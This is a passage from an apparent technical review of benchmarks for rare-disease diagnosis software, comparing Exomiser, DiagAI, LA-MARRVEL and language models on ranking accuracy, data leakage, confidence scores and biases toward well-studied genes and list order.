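Exomiser ranked the diagnosis in its top ten for 93.6% of patients. For most of the others, a better score would not have helped, because Exomiser had already filtered out the causal variant. The sequencing-quality filter removed about 1% of diagnoses and the frequency filter removed 2%. Another 3% involved variants that do not make every carrier ill, so a healthy relative who carries the variant can appear to rule it out.

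About three-quarters of the project's patients had no diagnosis, so a first-place rate of 82% among the rest means about 21 first-place results for every 100 people sequenced.

### Smaller tests on real patients

Genomics England uses Exomiser in its pipeline, so the program may have helped to find some of the 4,877 diagnoses it was later tested on. Cipriani and colleagues avoided this problem by testing it on 134 patients with inherited eye diseases, whom specialists had diagnosed from their exomes without using Exomiser. The program ranked the correct variants first for 74% of these patients when it used their phenotypes, but for only 3% when it did not.

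The phenotypes in that test were crude. Three ophthalmologists wrote one list of one to six HPO terms for each clinical diagnosis, so everyone with the same diagnosis had the same symptoms on record. Patients with achromatopsia, who see little or no colour, had faults in four different genes, but their symptom lists were identical and so could not show which gene was responsible. Neither the phenotypes nor the DNA variants were much use alone, but together they usually identified the gene, as the probability argument predicts.

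Genomics England tested Exomiser on 62 randomly chosen diagnosed patients from its project. Exomiser ranked the right answer first for 71% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 59% to 81%. The first-place figures range from 71% to 82%. The top-five figures vary less, at 92%, 92% and 94%, so they are a safer basis for deciding how far down the list to read.

Ruzicka, Ravel and colleagues ran a similar test on another disease with DiagAI, a commercial program from the French company SeqOne Genomics, where most of them work. Their paper, *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* (2026), used exomes from 966 adults with unexplained kidney disease. Geneticists had found a diagnosis for 196 of them, or 20%. DiagAI ranked the right answer first for 42% of the 196 when it ran without HPO terms and for 74% when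 it used them.

| Test | Patients | Variants only | Variants and phenotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, many diseases | 4,877 | 33% | 82% |
| Exomiser, eye disease | 134 | 3% | 74% |
| DiagAI, kidney disease | 196 | 42% | 74% |

In DiagAI's test, adding the patient's symptoms as HPO terms mainly changed the order of the gene list. The right gene was in the top 20 for 93% of patients when the terms were left out and 97% when they were included. DiagAI also gives the analyst a shortlist of variants. With HPO terms, the shortlist had a median of 12 variants and contained the causal one for 94.9% of diagnosed patients. If the lists for the other 770 patients were about as long, an analyst would read about 11,600 variants to find 186 diagnoses, or roughly 62 variants per diagnosis.

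Some of the 42% comes from looking up known answers. DiagAI's pathogenicity score was trained on the April 2024 version of ClinVar. The patients' exomes were sequenced between 2018 and 2022, so ClinVar already contained some of their variants and perhaps their own diagnoses. Of the 176 different causal variants, 85 had ClinVar entries, and the entry was the biggest influence on the score for 72 of these.

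Ruzicka and colleagues also tested the pathogenicity score alone on 62 causal missense variants that were missing from ClinVar. The score ranked none first, 27% in the top ten and 87% in the top 100. REVEL, a widely used predictor, ranked 13% first but only 61% in the top 100. This test is harder than the main one because missense variants are harder to judge than those that clearly disable a gene. But when a family's variant is new to laboratories, diagnosis will have to rely more on symptoms.

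A wrong ClinVar entry can also hide the cause. DiagAI's shortlists missed nine different causal variants, and ClinVar had listed seven of these as benign or uncertain when the training data were assembled. ClinVar has since reclassified one of the seven, in the kidney gene *COL4A4*, from benign to pathogenic, but DiagAI will not reflect the change until SeqOne retrains it.

### Published cases with variants inserted

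Few research groups have access to thousands of real genomes, so many tests build artificial ones. PhEval, the benchmark by Bridges and colleagues, uses 4,916 patients from 605 publications. Case reports usually give the causal variant but not the rest of the patient's DNA, so PhEval inserts each causal variant into a template exome, a file of another person's variants.

Bridges and colleagues compared four programs on symptoms alone (Exomiser, Phen2Gene, PhenoGenius and GADO) and three on symptoms plus variants (Exomiser, LIRICAL and AI-MARRVEL). Exomiser came first in both groups. Adding variants raised its area under the precision-recall curve from 0.02 to 0.76.

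The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the trade-off between precision and recall at every possible cut-off, and 1 is a perfect score. It is a stricter measure than the more familiar ROC curve, which shows how reliably the right gene ranks above the wrong ones. A causal gene ranked 50th of 20,000 is above 99.75% of the other genes, but an analyst must read 49 wrong ones to reach it, a precision of 2%. All four symptom-only programs scored well on the ROC measure even though their precision was very poor.

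The 0.76 is probably too high for real patients. Software inserts the causal variant into the file, so poor sequencing never causes it to be missed. For two smaller test sets, Bridges and colleagues identify the donor as a healthy person from a reference collection, whose exome should contain few other variants that look causal. Reusing one template also gives every test patient the same competing variants, whereas real patients have their own rare variants and sequencing errors.

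Exomiser also benefits from testing on published cases, because it exempts variants that ClinVar lists as pathogenic or likely pathogenic from its frequency and effect filters, and some of the published variants are in ClinVar. Bridges and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but consider it small. The cases are also concentrated in 277 diseases, with about 18 patients per disease, compared with fewer than four per gene in the 100,000 Genomes Project. A program can therefore score highly by handling a few well-described diseases well.

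An earlier test gives some idea of the size of this effect. Bone and colleagues simulated patients by inserting disease variants into volunteers' exomes from the 1000 Genomes Project, and Exomiser ranked the causal variant first in up to 97% of them. Exomiser also used that project's data to judge how common each variant was, so the volunteers' own variants were already in its data. Of 11 known causal variants from real patients, it ranked six first and all 11 in the top seven.

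For these reasons, 0.76 is a poor forecast of what a hospital would get. They don't cast doubt on the direction of PhEval's result, though, because thousands of real patients show the same improvement.

### Language models that reorder a shortlist

Language models have done much better with variants when another program has shortened the list first. In *LA-MARRVEL*, Lee, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested this at Baylor College of Medicine in Texas on patients from a commercial laboratory, the DDD project and the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. Each patient had variants in about 800 to 1,500 genes, too many to describe in one prompt.

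An older Baylor program, AI-MARRVEL, first reduces these to 100. It is a random forest, a large set of decision trees, trained on more than 3.5 million variants from diagnosed patients, according to *The Heart of Transformation*. LA-MARRVEL then writes a summary of each gene for the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The summary lists the gene's diseases with their symptoms and inheritance, and each variant's frequency, predicted damage and ClinVar entries. Claude ranks the genes ten times because its answer can change from one run to the next, and a voting method merges the ten lists.

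LA-MARRVEL ranked the causal gene first for about 78% of patients, compared with about 50% for Exomiser, 31% for LIRICAL and 12% to 15% for Claude alone. Much of Claude's shortfall reflects missing information, because it had neither AI-MARRVEL's shortlist nor its notes on the genes. The Claude model also dates from May 2025, and newer models may handle longer lists and need less help.

Based on the counts that Lee and colleagues give, AI-MARRVEL alone ranked the right gene first for 229 of about 356 patients, or 64%. The language model raised this by roughly 14 percentage points, to 78%. It moved the right gene out of first place for 20 of the 229 patients, so it must have moved the right gene into first place for about 70 others, including one with a fault in *VARS2*, which rose from 26th.

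Lee and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which mattered. Leaving out the patient's symptoms reduced accuracy the most. Leaving out the symptoms of each disease, but keeping its name, reduced accuracy almost as much as leaving out all the disease information. This suggests that the model could not reliably recall a disease's symptoms from a name such as "Stormorken syndrome".

*DeepBD* (2026) describes a similar program for genetic birth defects that reorders Exomiser's candidates. The program ranked the right variant first in 65.8% of cases, up from 49.0% with Exomiser alone, and in the top ten in 92.9%, up from 75.1%. Language models with an ordinary prompt ranked the right variant first in 38.7% to 44.4% of cases, worse than Exomiser's original order. DeepRare, given the same candidates, scored almost exactly what Exomiser did at every cut-off. However, a competitor ran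 this test, and the task was narrower than the disease diagnosis DeepRare was designed for.

### Every developer wins at home

Exomiser beat AI-MARRVEL in PhEval, whose developers include Exomiser's. AI-MARRVEL beat Exomiser in the LA-MARRVEL test, by AI-MARRVEL's developers. DiagAI beat both in SeqOne's test. Across all these comparisons on real patients, Exomiser's Recall@1 ranged from 49% to 82%.

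This pattern can arise without cheating, because versions and settings differ between tests. PhEval ran AI-MARRVEL 0.1.0, while Lee and colleagues ran version 1.0.0. SeqOne used a reduced version without access to HGMD, a commercial database of disease variants, and compared it with an Exomiser release older than the one in PhEval. Developers also know best how to set up their own programs. Bridges and colleagues describe an outside comparison of ten programs in which Exomiser's results differed sharply from earlier ones. Exomiser's developers traced the difference to parameter settings, which they could do only because the other team had published its data.

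Local frequency data also affect accuracy. In the 100,000 Genomes Project, Exomiser ranked the diagnosis in its top five for 94.3% of the patients sequenced without relatives, and LIRICAL did so for 85.2%. Jacobsen and colleagues, several of whom develop Exomiser, attribute much of the gap to the project's own frequency data, which Exomiser could use to discard errors that recur in many of the project's genomes. A hospital without such data would see a smaller difference, and perhaps a lower score from Exomiser.

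### A blinded contest

The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation (CAGI) is a series of contests in which teams make predictions about genetic data without seeing the answers. *Critical assessment of variant prioritization methods for rare disease diagnosis* (Stenton, O'Leary and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used families from the Rare Genomes Project, an American study that sequences people with undiagnosed diseases. The teams received the genomes and HPO terms of 30 families. The project's analysts had diagnosed 14 of the families, but the teams did not know how many.

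The organisers chose diagnosed families whose causal variants were not yet listed as disease-causing in ClinVar or HGMD, and delayed adding the variants to ClinVar until the contest ended. The assessor did not know which team had sent which predictions. Sixteen teams entered 52 models, and the table shows the best model from each of the five leading teams.

| Team | Ranked first, of 14 | In the top five, of 14 |
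|---|---|---|
| Invitae Moon | 9 | 13 |
| Lichtarge (Baylor) | 9 | 12 |
| enGenome | 7 | 10 |
| TCS | 5 | 10 |
| Exomiser | 6 | 9 |
| Average of all 52 models | 3.6 | 6.2 |

A very good program can find nearly all such diagnoses, but an average one put fewer than half in its top five. The winner succeeded in 13 of only 14 families, which is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 99%, and the order of the leading teams could easily change with other patients. The Lichtarge team also used its own judgement to merge parts of its list, so its result did not come from software alone. The entries date from 2021, well before LA-MARRVEL. CAGI's *Identify diagnostic variants in children with rare disease* (2025) announced a new round on the same project, with a deadline of 28 February 2026.

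Exomiser's misses show how much leakage can matter. Its best model ranked nine of the 14 diagnoses in the top five, or 64%, compared with 92% to 94% in the tests on already catalogued patients. In two of the five remaining families, the link between gene and disease was in the literature but not yet in OMIM, which Exomiser relies on. In a third, Exomiser had discarded the variant because it looked too harmless. By 2023 the databases included all three answers, and Stenton and colleagues expected a rerun to rank them at the top. That would raise the score to 12 of 14, or 86%, without any improvement in the method.

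Results from the contest and the 100,000 Genomes Project differ on how much sequencing relatives helps. The contest's 52 models did significantly better in families where both parents had given DNA. In the British project, Exomiser did about as well in the 1,591 patients sequenced without relatives as in the rest. The British result deserves more weight, because only five of the contest's diagnosed families lacked a parent's DNA. One of those five had a fault in *KCND2*, a gene not yet linked to any disease in OMIM, and no model ranked that gene first.

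The 16 undiagnosed families came closest to how a laboratory would want to use a ranker. The top teams' suggestions led to two new diagnoses. For one patient, three teams ranked a new variant in *TCF4* first or second. For another, a child with severe epilepsy, only enGenome paired two variants in *ASNS*, one of them deep in a non-coding region that most filters discard. RNA sequencing, which reads the messages a cell makes from its genes, showed that the *TCF4* variant and the non-coding *ASNS* variant both disrupted those messages. A clinical laboratory then confirmed the findings, and the second family began to pursue treatment with asparagine, which the *ASNS* gene normally helps to make.

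Most of the other suggestions for these families were not worth following up. For one child, the winning program's top choice was a variant in *GRIK2* that looked damaging and appeared in no population database. But a geneticist could rule it out because the child had inherited it from a healthy mother, it lay outside the part of the gene where variants cause the dominant disease, and the child had no second damaged copy of the gene, which the recessive disease requires.

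## Tests of hard cases and of confidence scores

A ranking program always puts something first, so it would be much safer if it could flag the patients for whom its first answer is probably right and leave the others to experts. *One Score, Two Decisions*, by Jiang, Fu and colleagues at the University of Glasgow and two Chinese institutions, tests how well existing programs can do this from symptoms alone, focusing mainly on the rarest diseases.

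### Accuracy by the rarity of the disease

Jiang and colleagues used Phenopacket Store, a public collection of HPO terms and confirmed diagnoses for 10,374 patients from published reports. They called a disease ultra-rare if Orphanet lists its prevalence as below 1 in 100,000, and less rare if it is at least that common. Orphanet gives no prevalence for more than half of the 780 diseases in the collection, so patients with those diseases formed a third group. The team gave each program only the HPO terms of 2,000 randomly chosen patients, 939 of whom had ultra-rare diseases. They asked the language models for a ranked list of five diseases with a confidence score for each. The table shows Recall@1 for some of the systems.

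| System | Less-rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, trained for medicine | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Simple phenotype retriever | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser, symptoms only | 21.2% | 13.3% |

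The first three rows come from a group of eight small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. None of the eight got more than 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases right. The retriever, which Jiang and colleagues wrote, ranks 8,553 diseases by adding up the information content of the findings that the patient shares with each disease's profile. Exomiser's row is not strictly comparable with the others because Exomiser ranks genes.

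Much of the fall from 40% to under 5% comes from the small models' good performance on a few well-known diseases. Neurofibromatosis type 1 alone accounts for 405 of the collection's 1,167 less-rare cases, and five diseases account for 60% of them. If every disease counts equally, the small models score only about 10% on the less-rare diseases and 1% to 5% on the ultra-rare ones, so they did poorly on most diseases.

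How often the medical literature mentions a disease may matter more than how rare it is. RareArena found that performance on its cases did not decline as diseases became rarer, but did decline as mentions in the literature became fewer. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by comparing less-rare and ultra-rare diseases with equal numbers of patients in the collection. The performance gap barely shrank, but their closest matching produced only 13 pairs, too few to settle the question.

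Model size helped a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, did about five times as well on ultra-rare diseases as the best small model. Its score of 22.4% slightly overstates its performance, because with reasoning on it gave no usable answer for 90 of the 939 patients, whose cases were harder than average. On the patients it answered both with and without reasoning, reasoning added 1.9 points. The study did not test any of the leading closed models, which may do even better.

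Software matched the language models' disease names to entries in OMIM, and it was worse at matching the names of ultra-rare diseases. That can't explain the result, because even if every failed match had hidden a correct answer, the best small model would have reached only 11.6%.

### The most a confidence score can achieve

Suppose a program commits itself only when it is confident and defers the other patients to an expert. Coverage, c, is the share of patients for whom it commits. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right. If the program's first answer is right for a share p of all patients, then

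selective accuracy ≤ min(1, p / c)

Among 1,000 patients with ultra-rare diseases, Llama-3.1-8B's first answer is right for 46. If a hospital wants the program to commit to an answer only for the 100 patients (10%) with the highest confidence scores, even a perfect score would select those 46 and 54 patients with wrong answers, so selective accuracy could not exceed 46%. Recalibrating the score cannot raise this limit because it only changes the order of the patients. Selective accuracy of 50% at 10% coverage is possible only if the program is right for at least 5% of all patients, and none of the eight small models reached that level.

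The hospital could relax its requirements by counting a success whenever the right disease is among the five listed. Recall@5 then replaces p, and the limit rules out only four of the eight models. The hospital could also commit to an answer for fewer patients. At 2% to 3% coverage, the limit for Llama-3.1-8B rises to 100%, but the model's accuracy there was about 11% because its stated confidence poorly predicted which answers were right.

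Stated confidence was often too crude to use. The four small models that Jiang and colleagues examined most closely each gave only 5 to 14 different confidence values on the ultra-rare cases. Llama-3.1-8B gave its highest confidence to 92% of the patients, and 5% of those answers were right.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better than the small models. With reasoning on, it was right for more than 10% of patients, so the limit no longer applied, and its most confident tenth of answers were about 79% accurate. That figure assumes that ties in confidence are broken in the model's favour, and breaking them at random would lower it. The published case reports may also have been in its training data. Still, the result suggests that language models need not fail as the small ones did.

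### Comparing the first two scores

For a program that scores every candidate, the obvious confidence signal is the top score. It works badly because part of the score reflects the patient's record and has nothing to do with which candidate is right. Jiang and colleagues write the score of candidate d for patient x as

s(d, x) = b(x) + r(d, x)

where b(x) is the part shared by all of that patient's candidates and r(d, x) is what distinguishes them. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes b(x):

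s₁ − s₂ = r₁ − r₂

Here is an example with invented scores.

| Patient | Findings recorded | Highest score | Second-highest score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 31 | 22 | 9 |

Patient A has the higher top score, mostly because a longer list of findings gives every disease more chances to match. But two diseases fit A almost equally well, whereas one disease fits B much better than any other, so selecting by the gap instead of the top score would choose B. In the real data, the retriever's top score depended largely on how many findings matched the leading disease (a correlation of 0.93).

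When ultra-rare cases were ranked by top score, the retriever's accuracy on the most confident tenth was 45.8%. When they were ranked by the gap, it was 81.0%. For Exomiser without variants, the top score could not identify the most confident tenth (94 patients) because the cut-off fell among 228 patients with identical scores. Accuracy could range from 0% to 4.3% depending on how the ties were broken. Selecting a tenth by the gap gave an accuracy of 29.0% (95% confidence interval 17.7% to 42.7%), compared with 13.3% for all ultra-rare patients. Selecting by the p-value that Exomiser reports with each result gave 7.5%, which was worse than no selection.

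An accuracy of 29% has some value, but about seven in ten of the selected answers are wrong. The figure applies only to Exomiser run on symptoms alone, because variant data can break ties between genes.

The gap between the first two diseases is not always a better signal than the top score. LIRICAL reports a combined likelihood ratio and a post-test probability for each disease, and both rank the diseases in the same order. The gap was slightly better than the top score when Jiang and colleagues used the likelihood ratios, but much worse when they used the probabilities. Some of LIRICAL's likelihood ratios exceed 10²⁹, so the leading disease had a probability close to 1 for 80% of patients, and for 28% the computed gap between the first two probabilities was zero. A clinic that measured the gap in probabilities, which are easier to read, would lose most of the information.

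The gap also cannot show whether the right answer is on the list. If a patient's disease is missing from the database, every candidate may fit badly, but one may still fit much less badly than the next. Subtracting one score from the other removes the part they share, which would have revealed the poor fit. Because every patient in the benchmark had a known diagnosis, Jiang and colleagues tested this on searches of scientific abstracts instead, deleting the relevant abstracts for some searches. The gap was the worst of three signals at detecting that nothing relevant remained. This is a serious weakness in a clinic, where many patients go undiagnosed.

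A hospital cannot tell from its program's scores alone whether a high top score or a large gap between scores is the better sign that the first answer is right. Two hospitals could have identical sets of scores, with the first answer right whenever the gap is large at one and whenever the top score is high at the other. Each hospital therefore has to check both signals against its own confirmed diagnoses.

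### How many patients a guarantee would need

The retriever's 81.0% accuracy was measured on past patients. To guarantee at least 80% accuracy for new ones, Jiang and colleagues estimate that they would need about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, over five times as many as the collection has.

The number is so large because 81% is only one point above the target, so the sampling error has to be smaller than one point. For n answers, a rough calculation at 90% confidence is

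1.28 × √(0.81 × 0.19 / n) < 0.01

which gives n of about 2,500, close to the 2,660 that Jiang and colleagues report. At 10% coverage, the program commits for only one patient in ten, so 2,660 answers require 26,600 patients. A less ambitious promise is much cheaper. Guaranteeing 70% would take about 50 answers, or 500 patients.

Those figures treat patients as independent, but a program that recognises a disease in one patient tends to recognise it in others. The sample's 939 patients with ultra-rare diseases provided only about as much evidence as 268 to 322 independent patients. The guarantee is also weaker for diseases that were absent when the threshold was set, and any real clinic will see such diseases. In trials on them, a method designed to break its guarantee at most 10% of the time broke it in 11% to 44% of trials.

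When Jiang and colleagues applied one gap threshold to all 2,000 patients, the program gave a confident answer for 200, and 58 of those answers were wrong. In 15 of the 58, the wrong disease shared a gene or a broader disorder with the right one, so the same test might still have found the cause. But seven of these 15 errors confused a dominant form with a recessive one. One patient had recessive Robinow syndrome, which affects the skeleton and face, and the program named the dominant form. The family could have had the right test and still been told the wrong risk for their next child.

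### When test cases and disease profiles share a source

The retriever's 25.6% on ultra-rare diseases is uncertain because of leakage, which is overlap between the test cases and the knowledge a program relies on. Suppose a paper describes the first five patients with a new disease. A curator codes their findings for the case collection, and the same paper supplies the disease's profile in the HPO database. A program tested on one of these patients is then comparing her findings with a profile based partly on them.

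For 61% of the ultra-rare cases, the patient's own paper is also a source for the disease's profile. One curator's account created 98.7% of the case records and also contributed about 21,800 entries to the HPO database. For 30% of the ultra-rare cases, the profile's frequencies are based on the same number of patients as the collection holds for that disease, which suggests that the curators counted the same people. Jiang and colleagues removed the overlap in two ways and measured the effect.

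| Findings removed from the correct disease's profile | Recall@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|
| None | 49.4% |
| Those that only the patient's own paper supports | 25.6% |
| All those that the patient's own paper supports | 5.2% |

The looser control probably leaves some leakage, because the same curator may have added a finding from another paper on the same disease. The stricter control deletes real medical knowledge. For example, if a patient's paper mentions deafness, this control removes deafness from the profile even when ten other papers report it. The true figure should lie between the two results, which differ fivefold.

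To narrow the range, Jiang and colleagues ran the same retriever on ultra-rare cases that other groups had collected. It ranked the right disease first for 23.0% of 243 patients (95% confidence interval 14.7% to 32.7%), which suggests a figure in the upper half of the range. Results varied widely, from 53.8% for 39 patients in a Canadian set to 19.8% for 177 in a German one and zero for 27 from a German outpatient clinic. A hospital whose patients resemble the last group should expect very little from the retriever. On a further set, drawn from published reports connected with the HPO project, it scored 52.0%, about the same as on the original collection before any control was applied.

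Leakage also makes it hard to say which kind of program is better. On ultra-rare diseases, the retriever is slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro under the looser control and far behind under the stricter one. The comparison is unequal under either control, because nobody can remove published case reports from a language model's training data. When Jiang and colleagues kept only the 2,441 patients whose own papers supported none of the matching findings, the retriever fell to 9.7% while DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 19.3%. These patients' diseases also have shorter profiles, which puts the retriever at a disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues applied no such control to Exomiser, so even its 13.3% may be too high, as may the 35.5% that Reese and colleagues found for it.

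Under all of these controls, the retriever was still 2.4 to 3.3 times as accurate on the tenth of cases where the gap indicated most confidence as it was on average. But under the strictest control, its accuracy on those cases was 12.3%, too low for any clinic to act on.

### Short and incomplete descriptions

Phenopacket Store's curators coded each patient's findings after the diagnosis was known, when they could tell which ones mattered. To imitate patients at an earlier stage, Jiang and colleagues deleted a share of each patient's findings, starting with the most distinctive. The table covers ultra-rare diseases.

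| Findings deleted | Retriever, Recall@1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (reasoning off), Recall@1 | Retriever's most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 18.6% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 16.6% | 5.6% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 13.9% | 4.5% | 39.8% |

The language model's performance fell more than the retriever's, even though its general medical knowledge could have helped fill in the missing details. The test was deliberately harsh because it deleted the most distinctive findings, and losing common ones would do less damage. The last column is the most worrying, because a confidence threshold that gave 83% accuracy on tidy records would give 40% on poor ones, and the user would have no warning.

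None of the 217 patients in the sample with only one or two recorded findings had a gap large enough to be marked as confident, compared with 24.6% of those with more than 15 findings. Yet the retriever was nearly as accurate for patients with one or two findings (19.4%) as for those with 8 to 11 (24.0%). The gap tends to grow with the number of findings, so a patient with a short record cannot qualify however well the first disease fits. Correcting for this reduces the accuracy of the most confident tenth from 81.0% to 70.7%. Patients at a first appointment, or in a clinic where nobody has time to code findings in detail, would benefit least from the feature.

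Chen and colleagues trained RaDaR on artificial cases with imperfect descriptions. They started each case with up to three typical findings of a disease and added others in proportion to how often they occur. They replaced up to three findings with the broader HPO term above them and swapped a few for findings of similar diseases. RaDaR still did far worse on extracted terms than on full notes, so this training did not make up for missing detail.

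### Asking for the missing findings

*HPOQuest* (Zaripova, Navab and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a system that starts from three findings and presents up to 20 yes-or-no questions about others. After each round, it ranks the diseases by how often the confirmed findings occur in them, then scores possible questions against the top 50. A question scores well if the finding is common in those diseases and rare in all others.

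Suppose the deaf girl's leading candidate is Jervell and Lange-Nielsen syndrome, and that fatigue and a prolonged QT interval each occur in 80% of its patients. If 20% of all diseases cause fatigue but only 1% cause a prolonged QT interval, HPOQuest's formula gives the question about the QT interval almost nine times the value of the question about fatigue. If the answer is yes, HPOQuest asks about more specific forms of the finding, and if it is no, HPOQuest removes the finding and everything beneath it in the hierarchy from its list of questions.

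The developers tested it on four of the public case sets in DeepRare's evaluation. They compared it with DeepRare on the same three findings, running both systems on the language model Qwen2.5-32B and switching off DeepRare's bank of similar cases.

| Test set | Patients | DeepRare, three findings: Recall@1 | HPOQuest: Recall@1 | DeepRare, three findings: Recall@5 | HPOQuest: Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
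| MME | 40 | 5.0% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| HMS | 88 | 12.5% | 15.9% | 22.7% | 25.0% |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 33.2% | 27.6% | 48.9% | 49.0% |

HPOQuest's big gain was on the smallest set, where 30 points is 12 patients. Over all 1,122 patients, it ranked the right disease first slightly less often than DeepRare without asking any questions (27% against 29%). It ranked the right disease in the top five slightly more often (46% against 42%). On HMS and RAMEDIS, the same language model with only a web search beat HPOQuest at both cut-offs.

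Questions helped most when the right disease was already among the 15 best matches for the first three findings. On the LIRICAL set, Recall@1 rose from 39.2% to 47.3% for those patients and fell from 26.0% to 24.0% for the rest. This is because questions designed to separate the leading candidates rarely bring in a disease that is not among them.

The test differed from a consultation in ways that could raise or lower the results. Software answered the questions from the patient's record and treated any finding missing from it as absent, whereas a doctor could have checked for it. But two of the three starting findings were the most distinctive in the record, and a new patient's first complaint is often vague. The language model also dates from 2024. Asking questions is a sensible idea, but this evidence does not yet show a consistent benefit.

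### Extracting findings from notes

Most of these tests start from findings that somebody has already coded. Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, tested whether software could do the coding. Their system, RARE-PHENIX, uses a language model to mark the findings in a patient's notes. It then searches the HPO for the ten terms closest in meaning to each finding and uses a language model to choose one. A ranking model then puts the terms most useful for diagnosis first. The developers trained the system on 2,671 patients from 11 centres of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network and tested it on 16,357 notes from 143 patients at a twelfth, Vanderbilt University Medical Center.

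RARE-PHENIX's lists were closer to those of the network's clinicians than an older program's were, scoring 0.70 against 0.58 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Before the final ranking step, the best version found 71% of the clinicians' terms, but only 43% of the terms it extracted were on the clinicians' lists. It therefore missed 29% of the clinicians' terms. Removing about that share of findings cut the accuracy of the retriever's most confident tenth from 83% to 62%, but that test removed the most distinctive findings, and the ones RARE-PHENIX misses may be different.

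Shyr and colleagues reviewed 271 of the missed terms and attributed 97% of them to how doctors write notes, rather than to failures of extraction. For example, a doctor had written "both feet appear to be small" where the clinicians' list had "Short foot". This count is generous, because the software's job includes turning a doctor's wording into the right term. Other missed findings were not in the notes at all, because the researchers used only notes from before the network's own examination. The clinicians' lists are also an imperfect standard. Some of the extra terms the software extracted, such as nausea, were real symptoms that the clinicians had considered unhelpful.

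The best version used LLaMA-2, a 2023 model, so a current model may well do better. Shyr and colleagues did not test whether the extracted terms lead to the right diagnosis.

### Well-studied genes

Language models learn about genes from what people have written about them, and they name famous genes too often. Kim, Wang and colleagues (*Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Llama 2 models to suggest genes for 276 diagnosed patients, who had faults in 165 different genes. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4 never named 88 of those genes. It named *FOXG1*, a gene for a severe brain disorder, in 29% of its top-50 lists, although no patient had a fault in it.

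The models named some genes too often, and these genes had many more Google Scholar results. *BRCA1*, best known for breast cancer, had 471,000, while *TAF1*, which the GPT models never named for any of its 14 patients, had 9,950. Other gene-ranking programs usually got nearly all the *TAF1* patients right. But those patients came from one article, which may also have supplied the gene's profile in the databases, so leakage could explain part of that success.

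The same bias can distort a test. Kim and colleagues collected 130 newer patients to check whether the models had memorised the old ones, and top-ten accuracy rose to 44%. They had found the new cases by searching for gene names on Google, which probably favoured well-known genes.

Many genes are well known because they often cause disease, so some preference for them is reasonable. The preference becomes an error when a model favours a gene beyond its real share of patients, as happened with *FOXG1*. Choosing from a list does not remove the problem. *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, by Neeley, Qi and colleagues, gave GPT-4-era models lists of up to 50 genes from 1,353 diagnosed patients. Genes with more entries in ClinVar tended to rank higher.

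Newer work suggests that the bias persists. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) reports that language models answered multiple-choice questions much more accurately about heavily studied genes than about neglected ones. Besides the amount of text about each gene, one possible reason is that well-studied genes often have meaningful names, while neglected ones may have only a string of letters and numbers. Curated databases also contain more information about well-studied genes, so switching to an older program reduces the bias without removing it. Patients are most likely to lose out if researchers have only recently linked their gene to a disease.

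### The order of the list

Neeley and colleagues found that the order in which candidate genes were listed affected their ranking, even though the order of a laboratory's list has no medical meaning. With 50 genes in the prompt, the causal gene's average rank worsened the later it appeared. They then split the genes at random into groups of five, asked GPT-3.5 for each gene's probability within its group, repeated this with new groups and averaged the results. This improved accuracy on all three sets of patients and helped more with long lists.

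The order of the genes matters especially when another program has sorted the list. If the gene Exomiser ranks highest comes first and the language model favours whichever gene comes first, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Merging several rankings, as Lee and colleagues do, cancels an order effect only if the genes appear in a different order each time. Results also vary considerably by chance between runs. Kim and colleagues ran each request three times, on settings meant to minimise randomness. Of the requests that found the right gene at least once, 27.5% did not find it every time.

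The recent evidence on candidate order comes from other fields. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, studied product and content recommendations and found that the order of the candidates can still change a model's scores and its preference between two items. In *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), which covers text search, standard methods did worse when the right passage came later in the list, while the performance of a method trained to resist this stayed nearly constant. *LELA* (2026), on matching names to database entries, reports that smaller models were more sensitive to order and that one of the tested models was hardly affected. The best current models may therefore have little trouble with a list of 50 genes. A laboratory can easily check by shuffling its list a few times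 and comparing the answers.

### Patients' ancestry

Very little published evidence shows whether these rankers work equally well for patients of different ancestries. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy by prevalence and by number of findings, but not by ancestry. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025) comes closest to a population test. It tested GPT-4o and a medical model, Meditron3-70B, on 4,917 cases in ten languages, including Chinese, Turkish and Spanish, and found similar accuracy across the languages.

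But the researchers produced the ten versions by translating the HPO terms of the same patients. The result therefore shows that a doctor can write in Turkish without losing much accuracy, but not that the program is as accurate for patients in Turkey. Its accuracy may well differ there, because the genes that most often cause a disease and the yield of sequencing both vary with ancestry. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the published cases would have to measure the program's accuracy on its own patients.

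## Use in hospitals and national sequencing programmes

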